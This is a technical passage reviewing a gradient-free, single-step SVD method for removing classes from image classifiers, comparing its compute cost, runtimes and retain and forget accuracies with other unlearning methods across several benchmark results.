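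Suppose the two outputs in the worked example are inputs to another layer instead of final scores. In the original network, that layer receives (1, 0) for dog images and (0, 0.71) for cat images. These directions are perpendicular, so the second layer's P_dis removes the second coordinate. After the first edit, however, the input for cats is (0.71, 0), whose second coordinate is already zero. The input for dogs is (1.5, −0.5), which the second edit changes to (1.5, 0). Here the mismatch between the original and edited inputs makes the second edit redundant for cats and helpful for dogs, because it removes the −0.5 that the first edit introduced.

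This may not work as well in larger networks. An edit to an early layer could push activations into directions that were weak in both samples, and the matrices for later layers would then contain little information about how to treat those directions. The grid search gives some protection because it measures the whole network's accuracy after all the edits and can reject a pair of coefficients that gives bad results. It cannot correct layers individually, because every layer uses the same two coefficients.

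An experiment with VGG11 on CIFAR-10 suggests that editing the early layers contributes to forgetting. Kodge and colleagues applied the method only from a chosen layer onwards. As they skipped more early layers, retain accuracy hardly changed, but forget accuracy kept rising. When they edited the whole network, the weights of early layers changed less than those of later ones, yet skipping these smaller changes still weakened forgetting. The experiment does not show whether recalculating the spaces after each edit would have worked better.

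Recalculating the spaces after each layer's edit would mean passing the sample through the changed network and decomposing the next layer's activations each time. The spaces would then depend on α_r and α_f, so the grid search would need new SVDs for every pair. DAMP also calculates its directions once, on the unedited network. Hatami and colleagues explain that recalculation would require repeated forward passes and would change the target directions from one step to the next. They edit the deepest layer first, but because the directions are fixed, the order doesn't affect the final weights.

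### Removing several classes

The method can remove several classes in one edit. Removing cats and dogs together requires a forget sample with images of both and a retain sample with images of the other eight classes. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Because the retain sample no longer includes dogs, the edit no longer protects directions that only cats and dogs share. This can make a group of related classes easier to remove than one of its members.

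Pooling the classes can also weaken the edit, because a direction's weight depends on its share of the sample's total squared length. If five forgotten classes each occupy one direction, and these directions are perpendicular and equally strong, each has a share of 0.2. At α_f = 3, each direction's weight is only 0.43, whereas a class removed alone would have a weight of 1. Increasing α_f to 30 raises the weight to 0.88. Related classes share directions, so pooling should reduce their weights less.

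Kodge and colleagues removed a CIFAR-100 superclass, a group of five related classes. Forget accuracy was 4.6% in VGG11 and 2.3% in ResNet18, compared with 0.3% in both networks when they removed single classes. The increase is consistent with dilution, but the experiment did not isolate its cause. Retain accuracy in VGG11 was 65.9% in both cases, while in ResNet18 it fell from 73.6% for single classes to 69.7% for the superclass. They also removed random sets of CIFAR-10 classes, with five runs per configuration, and report that the method remained effective.

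Requests may also arrive one after another. The method then starts again from the edited network, recording new activations, calculating new spaces and searching for coefficients again. If P₁ and P₂ are the discriminatory matrices for two successive requests, a layer's weights become W(I − P₁)ᵀ(I − P₂)ᵀ. The factors generally do not commute, and P₂ depends on the first edit, so removing cats and then dogs can give different weights from removing dogs and then cats. If cats were removed first, the retain sample for the second request has to leave them out, or the method would protect the directions it had tried to remove.

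Kodge and colleagues removed nine CIFAR-10 classes in sequence, from airplane to ship. Forget accuracy was zero throughout, and retain accuracy tended to rise in both VGG11 and ResNet18, which they attribute to the task becoming simpler. By the end only "truck" was left, so a network that always predicted "truck" would have had a retain accuracy of 100%. The early steps, when the network still had many classes to tell apart, are therefore a better test of whether repeated edits do cumulative damage. Hatami and colleagues ran a similar test of DAMP. They measured accuracy separately on the newly forgotten class and on all the classes forgotten so far, which would reveal whether a later edit had restored a class forgotten earlier. Both accuracies stayed near zero.

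## What gradient-free and single-step mean, and what they save

Kodge and colleagues describe their method as gradient-free and its weight update as single-step. Some unlearning methods have only one of these properties.

A method is gradient-free if it never calculates how a loss changes with the network's weights. That calculation requires a backward pass through the layers, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass that produces the outputs. A method is single-step if it changes the weights only once. Gradient descent has neither property, because each step needs a new gradient, calculated at the weights the previous step produced.

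### Methods with one property or neither

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced SSD, a method that is single-step but uses gradients. SSD estimates how important each weight is for the forget class (F_f) and for the whole training set (F_D). The estimate is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the log-probability that the network gives to the correct label. With the settings for ResNet18 on CIFAR data, SSD changes a weight w only if F_f is more than ten times F_D, and then replaces it with w·F_D/F_f. A weight that is 20 times as important for the forget class as for the training set therefore shrinks to 5% of its value. Removing the class "rocket" from a CIFAR-100 network changed 1.7% of the weights.

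SLUG (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2025, *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*) also uses gradients to make a single edit. It calculates the gradients of a forget loss and a retain loss once, at the original weights. It then picks a layer where the forget gradient is large relative to the weights and nearly perpendicular to the retain gradient, and moves that layer's weights along the forget gradient. It finds how far to move them with ten rounds of binary search, each using a small validation test. The experiments used models that link images with text or generate images, not ordinary classifiers.

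Other methods combine SVD with gradient training. *SEMU* (Sendera, Struski and colleagues, 2025) applies SVD to the gradient of a forgetting loss instead of to activations. It keeps the leading directions as matrices U and V and adds URVᵀ to the layer's weights. Training adjusts only R, a small square matrix that starts at zero. With ten directions, R has 100 entries, compared with 262,144 weights in a 512 by 512 layer, but training it still takes many gradient steps.

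Projected Gradient Unlearning, by Hoang and colleagues, also takes many gradient steps. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (Bai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies SVD to the gradient at every step and discards the weak components. A method can therefore use SVD without being gradient-free or single-step.

| Method | Gradient-free | Single-step | Main work besides the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
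| SVD method | Yes | Yes | SVD in every layer, scoring of candidate networks |
| MUpHT | Yes | Yes | SVD of forget-class activations, by default in one layer |
| DAMP | Yes | Yes | Class averages, one small classifier per stage |
| SSD | No | Yes | Gradients over the training set and the forget class |
| SLUG | No | Yes | Two gradients, ten trial step sizes |
| SEMU | No | No | SVD of a gradient, then training |
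| Projected Gradient Unlearning | No | No | SVD of activations, then training |

### Where the labels are less clear

On ImageNet, the SVD method's grid search builds and scores up to 25 edited networks before selecting one. The method still counts as single-step because every candidate starts from the original weights, but the term doesn't indicate how much computation the search requires.

Gradient methods also need a search. Kodge and colleagues tried seven learning rates for gradient ascent and 35 pairs of settings for SSD, and Foster and colleagues used 50 search runs to tune SSD. For gradient ascent, however, Kodge's team searched on only one class for each network and dataset pair, then used the same learning rate for all the other classes. The SVD algorithm repeats its search for every request, so its tuning advantage is smaller than the number of settings suggests.

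DAMP is harder to classify as gradient-free. Hatami and colleagues call it "gradient-free, and one-shot", but before the edit they train a logistic classifier at each of five stages of the network to tell forgotten images from retained ones. Each classifier's accuracy helps set how strongly DAMP edits that stage. Training these classifiers means minimising a loss, usually with gradients. But those gradients update only the classifiers' own few weights and aren't passed back through the network, so DAMP meets the definition above, though it would fail a stricter one that ruled out all optimisation.

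MUpHT is the clearest example of both properties. *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* describes it as "training-free" and "retain-set-free", since it needs only images of the forget class. Its one setting is the number of directions to remove, for which the paper lists a range of 1 to 10.

### How many images the edit needs

On ImageNet, Kodge and colleagues used 999 retained images and 500 forgotten ones, together about 0.12% of the 1.28 million training images. (The paper prints 0.0012%, which looks like the fraction 0.0012 with a percent sign added.) On CIFAR-10 they used 1,800 images, or 3.6% of the training set. The algorithm lists the images for scoring candidates separately, so the method may need more images in total.

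The same researchers varied the sample from 90 to 4,500 images in each of the two sets to see how small it could be. Forget accuracy reached zero at around 900 retained and 900 forgotten images. The caption gives the dataset as ImageNet, but the text describes 900 images as about 100 per retain class, which fits the nine retain classes of CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 999 retain classes, so 900 images could not include one from each.

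SSD needed more data than the SVD method in the ImageNet comparison. On the base-size transformer, SSD's retain accuracy fell from 79.9% with 9,990 retained images to 55.0% with 999, whereas the SVD method reached 78.5% with 999. SSD estimates the importance of 86 million separate weights, and a small sample probably makes that estimate noisy. The SVD method estimates directions that many images share.

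MUpHT can work with even less data. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* reports an unlearning accuracy of 87.1 from a single image, 97.1 from five and 99.6 from 450, removing one direction each time. The images need not come from the training set. On CIFAR-10, unlearning accuracy was 98.3 with ImageNet photographs of airliners, compared with 99.2 with CIFAR-10's own airplane images. A company that had deleted its training data could therefore still make this edit.

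### Counting the operations

Kodge and colleagues estimate the cost of their edit by counting multiplications. For a matrix layer with n inputs and m outputs and a sample of 1,499 images, the count is

1,499·nm + 1,499·n² + 2n³ + n²m.

The terms cover, in order, the forward pass, the SVD, the calculation of P_dis and its multiplication with the weights. The compute for one epoch of retraining, a single pass through the training set, is 3·1,280,000·nm. The factor of 3 is there because the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass.

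A transformer block of width h has four layers with h inputs and h outputs, one that expands h to 4h and one that reduces 4h to h. Adding up the six counts and dividing by the cost of an epoch gives

(49,467 + 162h) / 46,080,000.

At h = 768, the width of the base-size transformer, the edit takes 0.38% of the compute of one epoch. At h = 1,280, the paper's printed formula gives 0.56%. The paper reports about twice that, 1.17%, but either figure is small. At a width of 100,000, the formula gives 35%, consistent with the paper's observation that the edit still takes less compute than one epoch.

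This estimate covers a single pair of scaling coefficients. Each further pair repeats the last two terms of the count, so with 25 pairs at h = 1,280 the computation rises to about 11% of an epoch, plus the forward passes for scoring. The formula also counts one activation vector per image, whereas a transformer layer receives one for every patch. Counting all the patches would increase the computation for retraining proportionally but leave the n³ and n²m terms unchanged, so on this point the formula understates the saving. Retraining also takes many epochs; Kodge's team trained their CIFAR networks for 350.

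### Width and image resolution

For a layer with n inputs and N sampled activation vectors, the computation needed for a full SVD of the representation matrix grows in proportion to n·N·min(n, N), according to Sendera and colleagues. When N is larger than n, doubling the width of the layer quadruples this computation, and doubling the number of images doubles it. The computation for the matrix products that follow grows with the cube of the width and does not depend on the number of images. In a transformer block, the layer with 4h inputs accounts for 144 of the 162 units in the formula's cubic part, or 89%.

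Image resolution matters mainly in convolutional layers, where every position in the output adds a column to the matrix. Doubling an image's height and width gives about four times as many columns, so the SVD takes about four times as much computation. Memory can be a tighter limit than computing time. In the ImageNet version of VGG11, the second convolutional layer has 576 inputs per patch and 112 by 112 positions. If the sample has 999 images and the method keeps every patch, the matrix has 12.5 million columns and 7.2 billion entries, or 29 gigabytes at four bytes per entry.

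Hoang and colleagues avoid storing such a matrix. For a representation matrix R = UΣVᵀ, the product RRᵀ equals UΣ²Uᵀ, so decomposing RRᵀ gives the same directions and singular values. RRᵀ is only n by n, and they can compute it by adding each batch's contribution as the images pass through the network. In the VGG11 example it has 576 by 576 entries, however many patches there are. The SVD method needs only U and Σ, so it could use the same shortcut.

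### Measured runtimes

*pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* timed several methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 and with Swin-T, a vision transformer that limits attention to small windows of the image. The table gives minutes per removed class. For the SVD method, it lists the times reported for GF.

| Method | ResNet18 | Swin-T |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 35.65 | 62.69 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.29 | 4.10 |
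| SVD method | 0.41 | 1.24 |
| SSD | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.14 | not reported |
| MUpHT | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The SVD method was 87 times as fast as retraining on ResNet18, but plain gradient ascent was even faster, so avoiding gradients does not by itself make a method fast. Retraining took 182 epochs of about 12 seconds each, while the SVD method took 25 seconds, or about two epochs. Relative to an epoch, that is much longer than the operation count suggests for ImageNet. One reason is that a CIFAR-10 epoch has smaller images and only about a twenty-fifth as many of them, while the edit still has to decompose and multiply matrices for every layer.

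MUpHT saves most of this time by editing only the last layer and skipping the retain space. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100, editing the last layer (the sixteenth) took 0.004 minutes, compared with 0.038 minutes for the eighth.

The paper does not state what these times cover, but they probably exclude the search for settings, because one search served all the classes. If the SVD method had to search again for each class, as its algorithm does, it could take considerably longer than 0.41 minutes.

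Speed-ups reported in different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. Foster and colleagues measured about 120 seconds for SSD to remove "rocket" from ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, against 1,805 for retraining, so SSD was 15 times as fast. In the MUpHT comparison, SSD took about 13 seconds on CIFAR-10 and was 170 times as fast as retraining. Foster and colleagues included the time taken to load the model and calculate the metrics, to imitate a real request from start to finish. The hardware and the length of retraining also differed between the two comparisons.

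Which of two methods is faster can depend on the hardware. Kodge and colleagues removed one ImageNet class from the base-size transformer and averaged three runs. SSD was the fastest method they tested on an Nvidia A40 GPU, but it was about 60% slower than the SVD method on a 32-core CPU. A plausible explanation is that GPUs speed up forward and backward passes more than they speed up SVD. The paper does not specify whether its runtimes include the grid search, whose runtime could change the order on either machine.

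### When the saving matters

For a single request on CIFAR-10, any of these methods saves about half an hour of computing, which hardly justifies accepting an approximate result. The case for these methods is stronger for large models. On ImageNet, Kodge's team had enough compute to try up to 25 candidate edits per class, but not to retrain the model. The case is strongest when the training data is no longer available, because retraining is then impossible and a method that needs 1,500 images, or five, may be the only option.

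A fast edit also helps when removal requests are frequent and each needs a prompt answer. At the speeds measured for ResNet18, a hundred separate removals would take 59 hours by retraining and 41 minutes by the SVD method. If the requests can wait, one retraining run can remove all the classes together in the time it takes to remove one.

Some methods store results so that repeated requests take even less computation. SSD can calculate the importance of each weight for the whole training set once and then discard the data. Foster and colleagues found that this step accounts for 84% of SSD's computing time, so later requests need only the remaining 16%. Hoang and colleagues store the decomposition of RRᵀ for the full training set and obtain the retained part by subtraction, R_rR_rᵀ = RRᵀ − R_fR_fᵀ, which requires only the forgotten images. They argue that the stored result remains valid after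 an edit because their projected steps barely change the network's response to retained data. The SVD method changes those responses more freely and starts over with each request.

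## Accuracy across architectures and datasets

A fast edit is useful only if the network still recognises the retain classes and no longer recognises the forget class. Kodge and colleagues tested the SVD method on three datasets, and three other groups have since included it in their own comparisons. When a single class was unlearned, two of these groups found results fairly close to the original, and the third found much worse results. The results for unlearning several classes at once conflict.

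### The original tests

For each network, Kodge's team removed ten classes, one at a time, and averaged the results. The ten classes were all of those in CIFAR-10, every tenth class in CIFAR-100 and every hundredth class in ImageNet. The team scored the grid search candidates on training images, so the test images did not influence the choice of coefficients.

The table gives percentages, with standard deviations over the ten classes. ViT-B/16 is the base-size vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

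| Dataset and network | Retain accuracy, original | Retain accuracy, retrained | Retain accuracy, SVD method | Forget accuracy, SVD method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 91.58 | 92.58 | 91.77 ± 0.69 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.89 | 94.81 | 94.19 ± 0.50 | 0.03 ± 0.09 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 69.22 | 68.97 | 65.94 ± 1.21 | 0.3 ± 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 76.64 | 76.81 | 73.60 ± 1.41 | 0.3 ± 0.48 |
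| ImageNet, VGG11 | 68.61 | none | 66.41 ± 0.60 | 0.6 ± 1.35 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 80.01 | none | 78.47 ± 0.84 | 0.2 ± 0.63 |

Forget accuracy is close to zero everywhere, and the remainder comes from a handful of images. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so an average of 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.48 would result if the network recognised one image in each of three classes and none in the other seven. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the transformer's 0.2 ± 0.63 corresponds to a single image out of 500. These differences are too small to rank methods, so retain accuracy is more informative.

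On CIFAR-10, retain accuracy was 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points lower after the edit than after retraining. On CIFAR-100, it was 3.0 and 3.2 points lower. The edited VGG11 was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the original network, because nine classes are easier to tell apart than ten, but it was less accurate than the retrained one.

There is no retrained network for ImageNet, so the unlearned networks can only be compared with the originals, which were 2.2 points more accurate for VGG11 and 1.5 points more accurate for the transformer. The original is probably a good substitute for a retrained network, because removing one class in a hundred changed the accuracy of retrained CIFAR-100 networks by at most 0.25 points, and removing one in a thousand should matter even less.

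It is not clear why CIFAR-100 suffered most. The number of classes can't be the whole reason, since ImageNet has ten times as many. The size of the retain sample can't be either, since it had ten images per class on CIFAR-100 and only one on ImageNet.

Kodge and colleagues also edited four other vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For a given patch size, the large version lost less than the base version: 0.4 points against 1.5 with 16-pixel patches, and 1.4 against 2.5 with 32-pixel patches. The most accurate of them, ViT-H/14, fell from 85.48% to 84.35%. Average forget accuracy was 0.4% or less in all of them. (For the large transformer with 16-pixel patches it was 0.22 ± 0.67, which fits one recognised image across nine classes, so one of the ten runs may be missing.)

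### Methods that kept more accuracy

The SVD method did not have the best accuracies in its own paper, but it had higher retain accuracy than NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on forgotten images with descent on retained ones, for all six dataset-network pairs. The lead ranged from 0.04 points for VGG11 on ImageNet to 7.3 points for VGG11 on CIFAR-100.

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, SSD, which shrinks individual weights, had a retain accuracy of 76.52%, almost the same as retraining and higher than the SVD method's 73.60%. Its forget accuracy was 1.6 ± 5.06%, which is consistent with SSD forgetting nine classes completely and keeping 16% accuracy on the tenth. SSD also kept more accuracy on the ImageNet transformer, but only with ten times as many retained images.

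SCRUB is a gradient method that trains the network to match the original's outputs on retained images and diverge from them on forgotten ones. In Kodge's comparison, SCRUB had higher retain accuracy than the SVD method for all six pairs, by 0.2 to 3.15 points. Its forget accuracy was zero for five pairs and 2% for the ImageNet transformer. These were its results even though Kodge's team limited it to a few optimisation steps for most networks, so that it would not use much more computation than their own method.

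The paper still ranks the SVD method above SCRUB on all the CIFAR networks. Its ranking score is the product of retain accuracy, 100 minus forget accuracy, and a score from a membership inference attack. SCRUB's attack score on those networks was zero, which made its whole product zero, so the SVD method's lead over SCRUB depends on how much weight that attack deserves. The abstract reports an average accuracy improvement of 1.38% over the baselines on ImageNet. This can't be a lead in retain accuracy over the best baseline, because SCRUB averaged 72.98% across the two networks and the SVD method averaged 72.44%.

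### Tests by other groups

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025) obtained figures close to the original ones in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*. For ResNet18, retain accuracy was 94.17% on CIFAR-10 and 74.31% on CIFAR-100, and forget accuracy was zero on both. They trained their networks for at most 201 epochs instead of 350, with a learning rate ten times as high, and removed a different set of CIFAR-100 classes, from "apple" to "bottle". The original results therefore don't seem to depend on one training recipe or choice of classes.

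The same three researchers wrote *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, and the two papers have identical figures for gradient ascent and fine-tuning, so they should count as one set of experiments. Wang and colleagues compared seven existing methods, which did not include SCRUB or SSD. Of the seven, the SVD method had the highest retain accuracy on both CIFAR datasets with both networks. Wang's own method, which fine-tunes the network towards outputs with the forgotten class removed, had even higher retain accuracy. Because the team were proposing a rival method, they had no reason to favour the SVD method, which makes its result more convincing.

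*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes its own methods, reports somewhat larger losses for single classes, but again almost complete forgetting. *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* reports much worse figures for a method it labels GF. GF is almost certainly the SVD method, because the label matches "gradient-free" in the subtitle of Kodge's paper and its two listed settings are α_r and α_f.

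The next table shows all three groups' results for removing one class. It includes SVHN, a dataset of photographed house-number digits, and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. For *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting*, forget accuracy is 100 minus the unlearning accuracy.

| Test | Dataset and network | Retain accuracy, retrained | Retain accuracy, SVD method | Forget accuracy, SVD method |
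| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | MNIST (handwritten digits), ResNet18 | 99.64 | 99.37 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 93.45 | 91.34 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.83 | 94.17 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, VGG19 | 69.66 | 67.61 | 0 |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 77.25 | 74.31 | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 94.74 | 92.02 | 0 |
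| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 76.01 | 71.09 | 0 |
| Gao and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 66.52 | 64.43 | 2.0 |
| *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 94.69 | 84.18 | 5.9 |
| *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* | SVHN, ResNet18 | 95.97 | 93.81 | 8.8 |
| *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* | CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 80.85 | 64.42 | 5.9 |

### Why one comparison came out so much worse

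For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the SVD method lost less than a point of retain accuracy in two of these papers and more than ten points in *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting*. Part of the difference in forget accuracy comes from how the groups measured it. The MUpHT comparison appears to measure unlearning accuracy on the forgotten training images, since the original CIFAR-100 network misclassifies only 2.5% of them but about a quarter of the test images. Networks classify their training images more accurately than new ones, so an edited network may still classify some forgotten training images correctly even when it misclassifies every test image of that class. But this difference in measurement cannot explain a ten-point loss of accuracy on test images of other classes.

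A likelier cause is that the comparison used one pair of scaling coefficients for all classes instead of searching again for each. Kodge and colleagues show how much the coefficients matter by removing "cat" from VGG11 on CIFAR-10. They held one coefficient at its best value and tried eight values for the other, from 0.3 to 1000. Retain accuracy rose with α_r and fell as α_f increased. With α_f at 3, the network recognised no cats while α_r was below 100. With α_r at 100, it recognised none once α_f was above 1. (The main text also states that forget accuracy increases with α_f, but the appendix has it decreasing, which agrees with both the formula and the range of zeros.)

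The best pair for cats, α_r = 100 and α_f = 3, is close to settings at which the network starts to recognise cats again. This is because only retain accuracy can raise the search score once forget accuracy is zero, so the search tends to select the weakest edit that still removes the class. A class that needs a slightly stronger edit would remain partly recognisable with the same coefficients.

Moving α_r one step up the grid, from 100 to 300, raises the retain-space weight of a direction with 1% of the squared length from 0.50 to 0.75. If that direction also belongs to the forget space, the edit removes half as much along it as it did at 100.

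Using the same coefficients for every class would also explain why the SVD method did badly on both measures in the MUpHT comparison, since those coefficients could be too strong for some classes and too weak for others.

One difficulty with this explanation is that Kodge and colleagues list a single best pair of coefficients for CIFAR-10. If that pair gave their results for all ten classes, a search for the best shared pair should have found it or something similar, because it lies well inside the ranges in *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting*. But a coarse grid might have missed it, or the same coefficients might work less well on networks trained differently.

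SSD also had to use one setting for all classes, yet on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 it unlearned every class completely and kept a test accuracy of 92.84%, so a shared setting does not hurt every method. It probably contributed to the SVD method's poor result, but differences in the networks, the image samples or the code may have mattered as much. The figures may also contain a simple error, because the average unlearning accuracy is 94.14 for both ResNet18 and Swin-T.

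Wang and colleagues list the training budgets of several other methods but give no scaling coefficients for the SVD method, so their good results could have come from either searching for coefficients separately for each class or using one pair for all classes.

### Which way of tuning is fairer

The per-class coefficient search is part of the published method. It uses only training images and needs no retrained network for comparison, so a company could run it for every deletion request. A test with fixed coefficients omits a step that Kodge and colleagues consider necessary, but it still measures how well the method works for someone who wants to set it up once and apply it without further checks.

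But the original comparison wasn't even-handed either, because Kodge's team used one learning rate for NegGrad+ on all classes. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, the SVD method's retain accuracy was 4.3 points higher than NegGrad+'s, and some of this lead may come from the difference in tuning.

The results for SSD show how much such choices can matter. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, SSD's average retain accuracy was 85.76% in Kodge's tests and 92.84% in *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting*. Both papers propose a competitor to SSD, so neither team had a motive to tune it especially well, yet the results differ by about seven points.

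A fairer comparison would give each method the same number of trials per request and the same images for choosing between them, and would count the trials in its runtime. The benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, with 300 configurations per method, comes closer to meeting the first condition than any of the comparisons above. Counting the search in the runtime would favour methods with few settings, such as MUpHT, over the SVD method with its lists of up to 25 pairs.

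### Removing several classes

Results conflict most when several classes are removed in one edit. Kodge and colleagues removed a CIFAR-100 superclass of five related classes, and Gao and colleagues removed 3 to 20 classes.

| Test | Dataset | Classes removed | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kodge and colleagues | CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 5 of 100 | 65.94 | 4.6 |
| Kodge and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 5 of 100 | 69.74 | 2.3 |
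| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3 of 10 | 94.05 | 57.4 |
| Gao and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 10 of 100 | 73.10 | 55.6 |
| Gao and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet | 20 of 200 | 65.45 | 59.0 |

In Gao's tests, the original networks correctly classified 94% of the images to be forgotten on CIFAR-10, 76% on CIFAR-100 and 66% on Tiny-ImageNet. The edit reduced this accuracy a good deal on CIFAR-10, less on CIFAR-100 and hardly at all on Tiny-ImageNet. Four gradient-based methods in the same comparison, including SCRUB and NegGrad+, reduced it to below 6% on all three datasets, so these classes could be removed.

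*pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* also reports a poor result for removing ten CIFAR-100 classes from ResNet18. The edited network still recognised 35% of the forgotten images, on average. Its test accuracy was 63.93%, compared with 69.48% for retraining and 75.41% for the original network. Removing classes should make the task easier, so retraining's lower score suggests that the test set probably still included the ten removed classes, which a retrained network always gets wrong. If so, accuracy on the other ninety classes was about 77% for retraining and roughly 68% for the SVD method.

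Pooling classes reduces each direction's share of the forget sample, which weakens the edit. The edits behind Gao's figures seem to have been too weak, since retain accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the original networks while the edited networks still recognised more than half of the forgotten images.

A stronger setting would probably have done better. The formula that the SVD method uses to rank its candidates gives the CIFAR-10 result a score of 94.05 × (1 − 0.574), or about 40. Any network that forgot all three classes and kept a retain accuracy above 40% would have scored higher. Kodge's list for CIFAR-10 includes an α_r as low as 10, which removes much more than an α_r of 100. So Gao's experiments either did not search strong enough edits or reused coefficients from single-class removal.

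The superclass was also a favourable choice, because related classes should be easier to remove together than unrelated ones. However, Kodge and colleagues report that unlearning random sets of CIFAR-10 classes did not make the method less effective. This is hard to reconcile with a forget accuracy of 57% for three classes, unless the coefficients differed.

Even on the superclass, the SVD method was not clearly the best. With ResNet18, NegGrad+ had a higher retain accuracy (70.55%) and a lower forget accuracy (0.7%) than the SVD method. With VGG11, NegGrad+ again had a lower forget accuracy (0.2% against 4.6%), but its retain accuracy was eight points lower. The comparison did not include SCRUB or SSD.

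### Differences between classes

Most of these figures are averages over the choice of forget class, and the spread differs by dataset. Retain accuracy varies somewhat even after retraining, because removing a difficult class leaves an easier task than removing an easy one. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Kodge and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.52 points after retraining and 0.50 after the edit, so the edit added no visible spread. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 0.50 after retraining and 1.41 after the edit. The average loss of about three points on CIFAR-100 probably combines small losses for some forget classes with much larger ones for others.

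An average can hide a rare but complete failure and understate how well a method does otherwise. In Kodge's tests, SSD's retain accuracy for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 85.76 ± 25.76. If nine runs had the same accuracy and one differed, the nine were at 93.9% and the other at 12.5%. A network that gives every image the same retained label gets 11.1%, so SSD seems to have destroyed the network when forgetting one class and done about as well as the SVD method when forgetting the others.

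The SVD method's result on SVHN in *pH-Strips for Selective Forgetting* conceals a failure of another kind. Its unlearning accuracy of 91.17 ± 19.02 over ten digits means an average forget accuracy of 8.83%. Call the ten forget accuracies f₁ to f₁₀. The largest of them is at least

(f₁² + … + f₁₀²) / (f₁ + … + f₁₀),

because this ratio is an average of the ten values in which each value counts in proportion to its size. The mean and standard deviation determine both sums, and the ratio comes to about 46. After at least one of the ten edits, then, the network still recognised nearly half of the images it was supposed to forget. The same calculation for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 gives at least 17% for the worst class.

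Ten classes are also a small sample of ImageNet's 1,000. If the method failed on one class in twenty, a random sample of ten would include none of the failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Average accuracy over the 999 retain classes also changes little when only a few of them are damaged. If five similar classes each lost 20 points, retain accuracy would fall by only 0.1 points.

*Challenging Forgets* (2024) found that unlearning results vary substantially with the data chosen for forgetting. It proposes searching for the forget set on which a method does worst, and extends the idea to whole classes. Reporting all ten of the SVD method's results, or just the worst one, would help someone who has to remove a particular class and cannot choose an easy one.

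Some benchmarks test only one class. *MUBox* (2025) runs 23 unlearning methods with the settings from their original papers and by default removes data from class 0, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". Using published settings is a good way to check whether results carry over to another group's networks, but testing one class doesn't show whether the settings suit the others. In one test, *MUBox* deletes only 1,000 images, a fifth of the class. A network retrained without them would still recognise airplanes, so methods that damage the class as a whole score lower.

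### Differences between training runs

The random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training images, so two networks of the same type trained on the same images with different seeds end up with different weights. An edit might work better on one of these networks than on the other. Kodge's standard deviations probably do not capture this variation, because all ten edits seem to have started from a single trained network.

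The results table suggests that each architecture's CIFAR-10 results come from a single original network. The original networks have the same average retain and forget accuracy, 94.89% for ResNet18 and 91.58% for VGG11. When one network is tested with each of ten equally large classes as the forget class in turn, both averages must equal its overall accuracy. With a different network for each class, they would match only by chance. Wang and colleagues used three seeds, and their two averages for the original ResNet18 differ slightly, at 94.74% and 94.42%. They average their results over the seeds and don't report the variation between them.

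Comparing different groups' networks gives a rough idea of how much accuracy varies between separately trained networks. Before any unlearning, Kodge's ResNet18 had an accuracy of 76.64% on CIFAR-100 and Wang's had a retain accuracy of 77.24%. This 0.6-point difference comes from the training recipe as well as the seed. SCRUB's lead over the SVD method on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network was also 0.6 points. Starting both methods from the same network removes some of this variation, but repeated training runs would be needed to show that such a small lead is reliable. The three-point loss on CIFAR-100 is better supported, since two groups found about the same loss with separately trained networks, and Gao and colleagues found a larger one.

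The random sample of images used for the decomposition is another source of variation. On ImageNet the method uses one photograph of each retained class, so a second draw would replace the whole retain sample. The tests described here do not separate the effect of the draw from the effect of the class.

### Replication and untested data

No study appears to be devoted to replicating the SVD method, and the independent figures all come from papers that use it as a baseline. Kodge and colleagues have published their code, which should make replication easier, but their written description contains at least one puzzling number. It lists 990 forgotten images per class for CIFAR-100, although each class has only 500 training images. The number may be a misprint, or the sample may contain repeated or altered copies of images.

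The SVD method also seems to have no published results on medical images or faces. It could be less accurate on faces than on these benchmarks because a face recogniser may have thousands of classes that all resemble one another, so the forget space of one person would overlap heavily with the retain space. There may also be only a few photographs of the person who asks for deletion, whereas the method's tests used hundreds of images of each forgotten class.

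## Classes that share features

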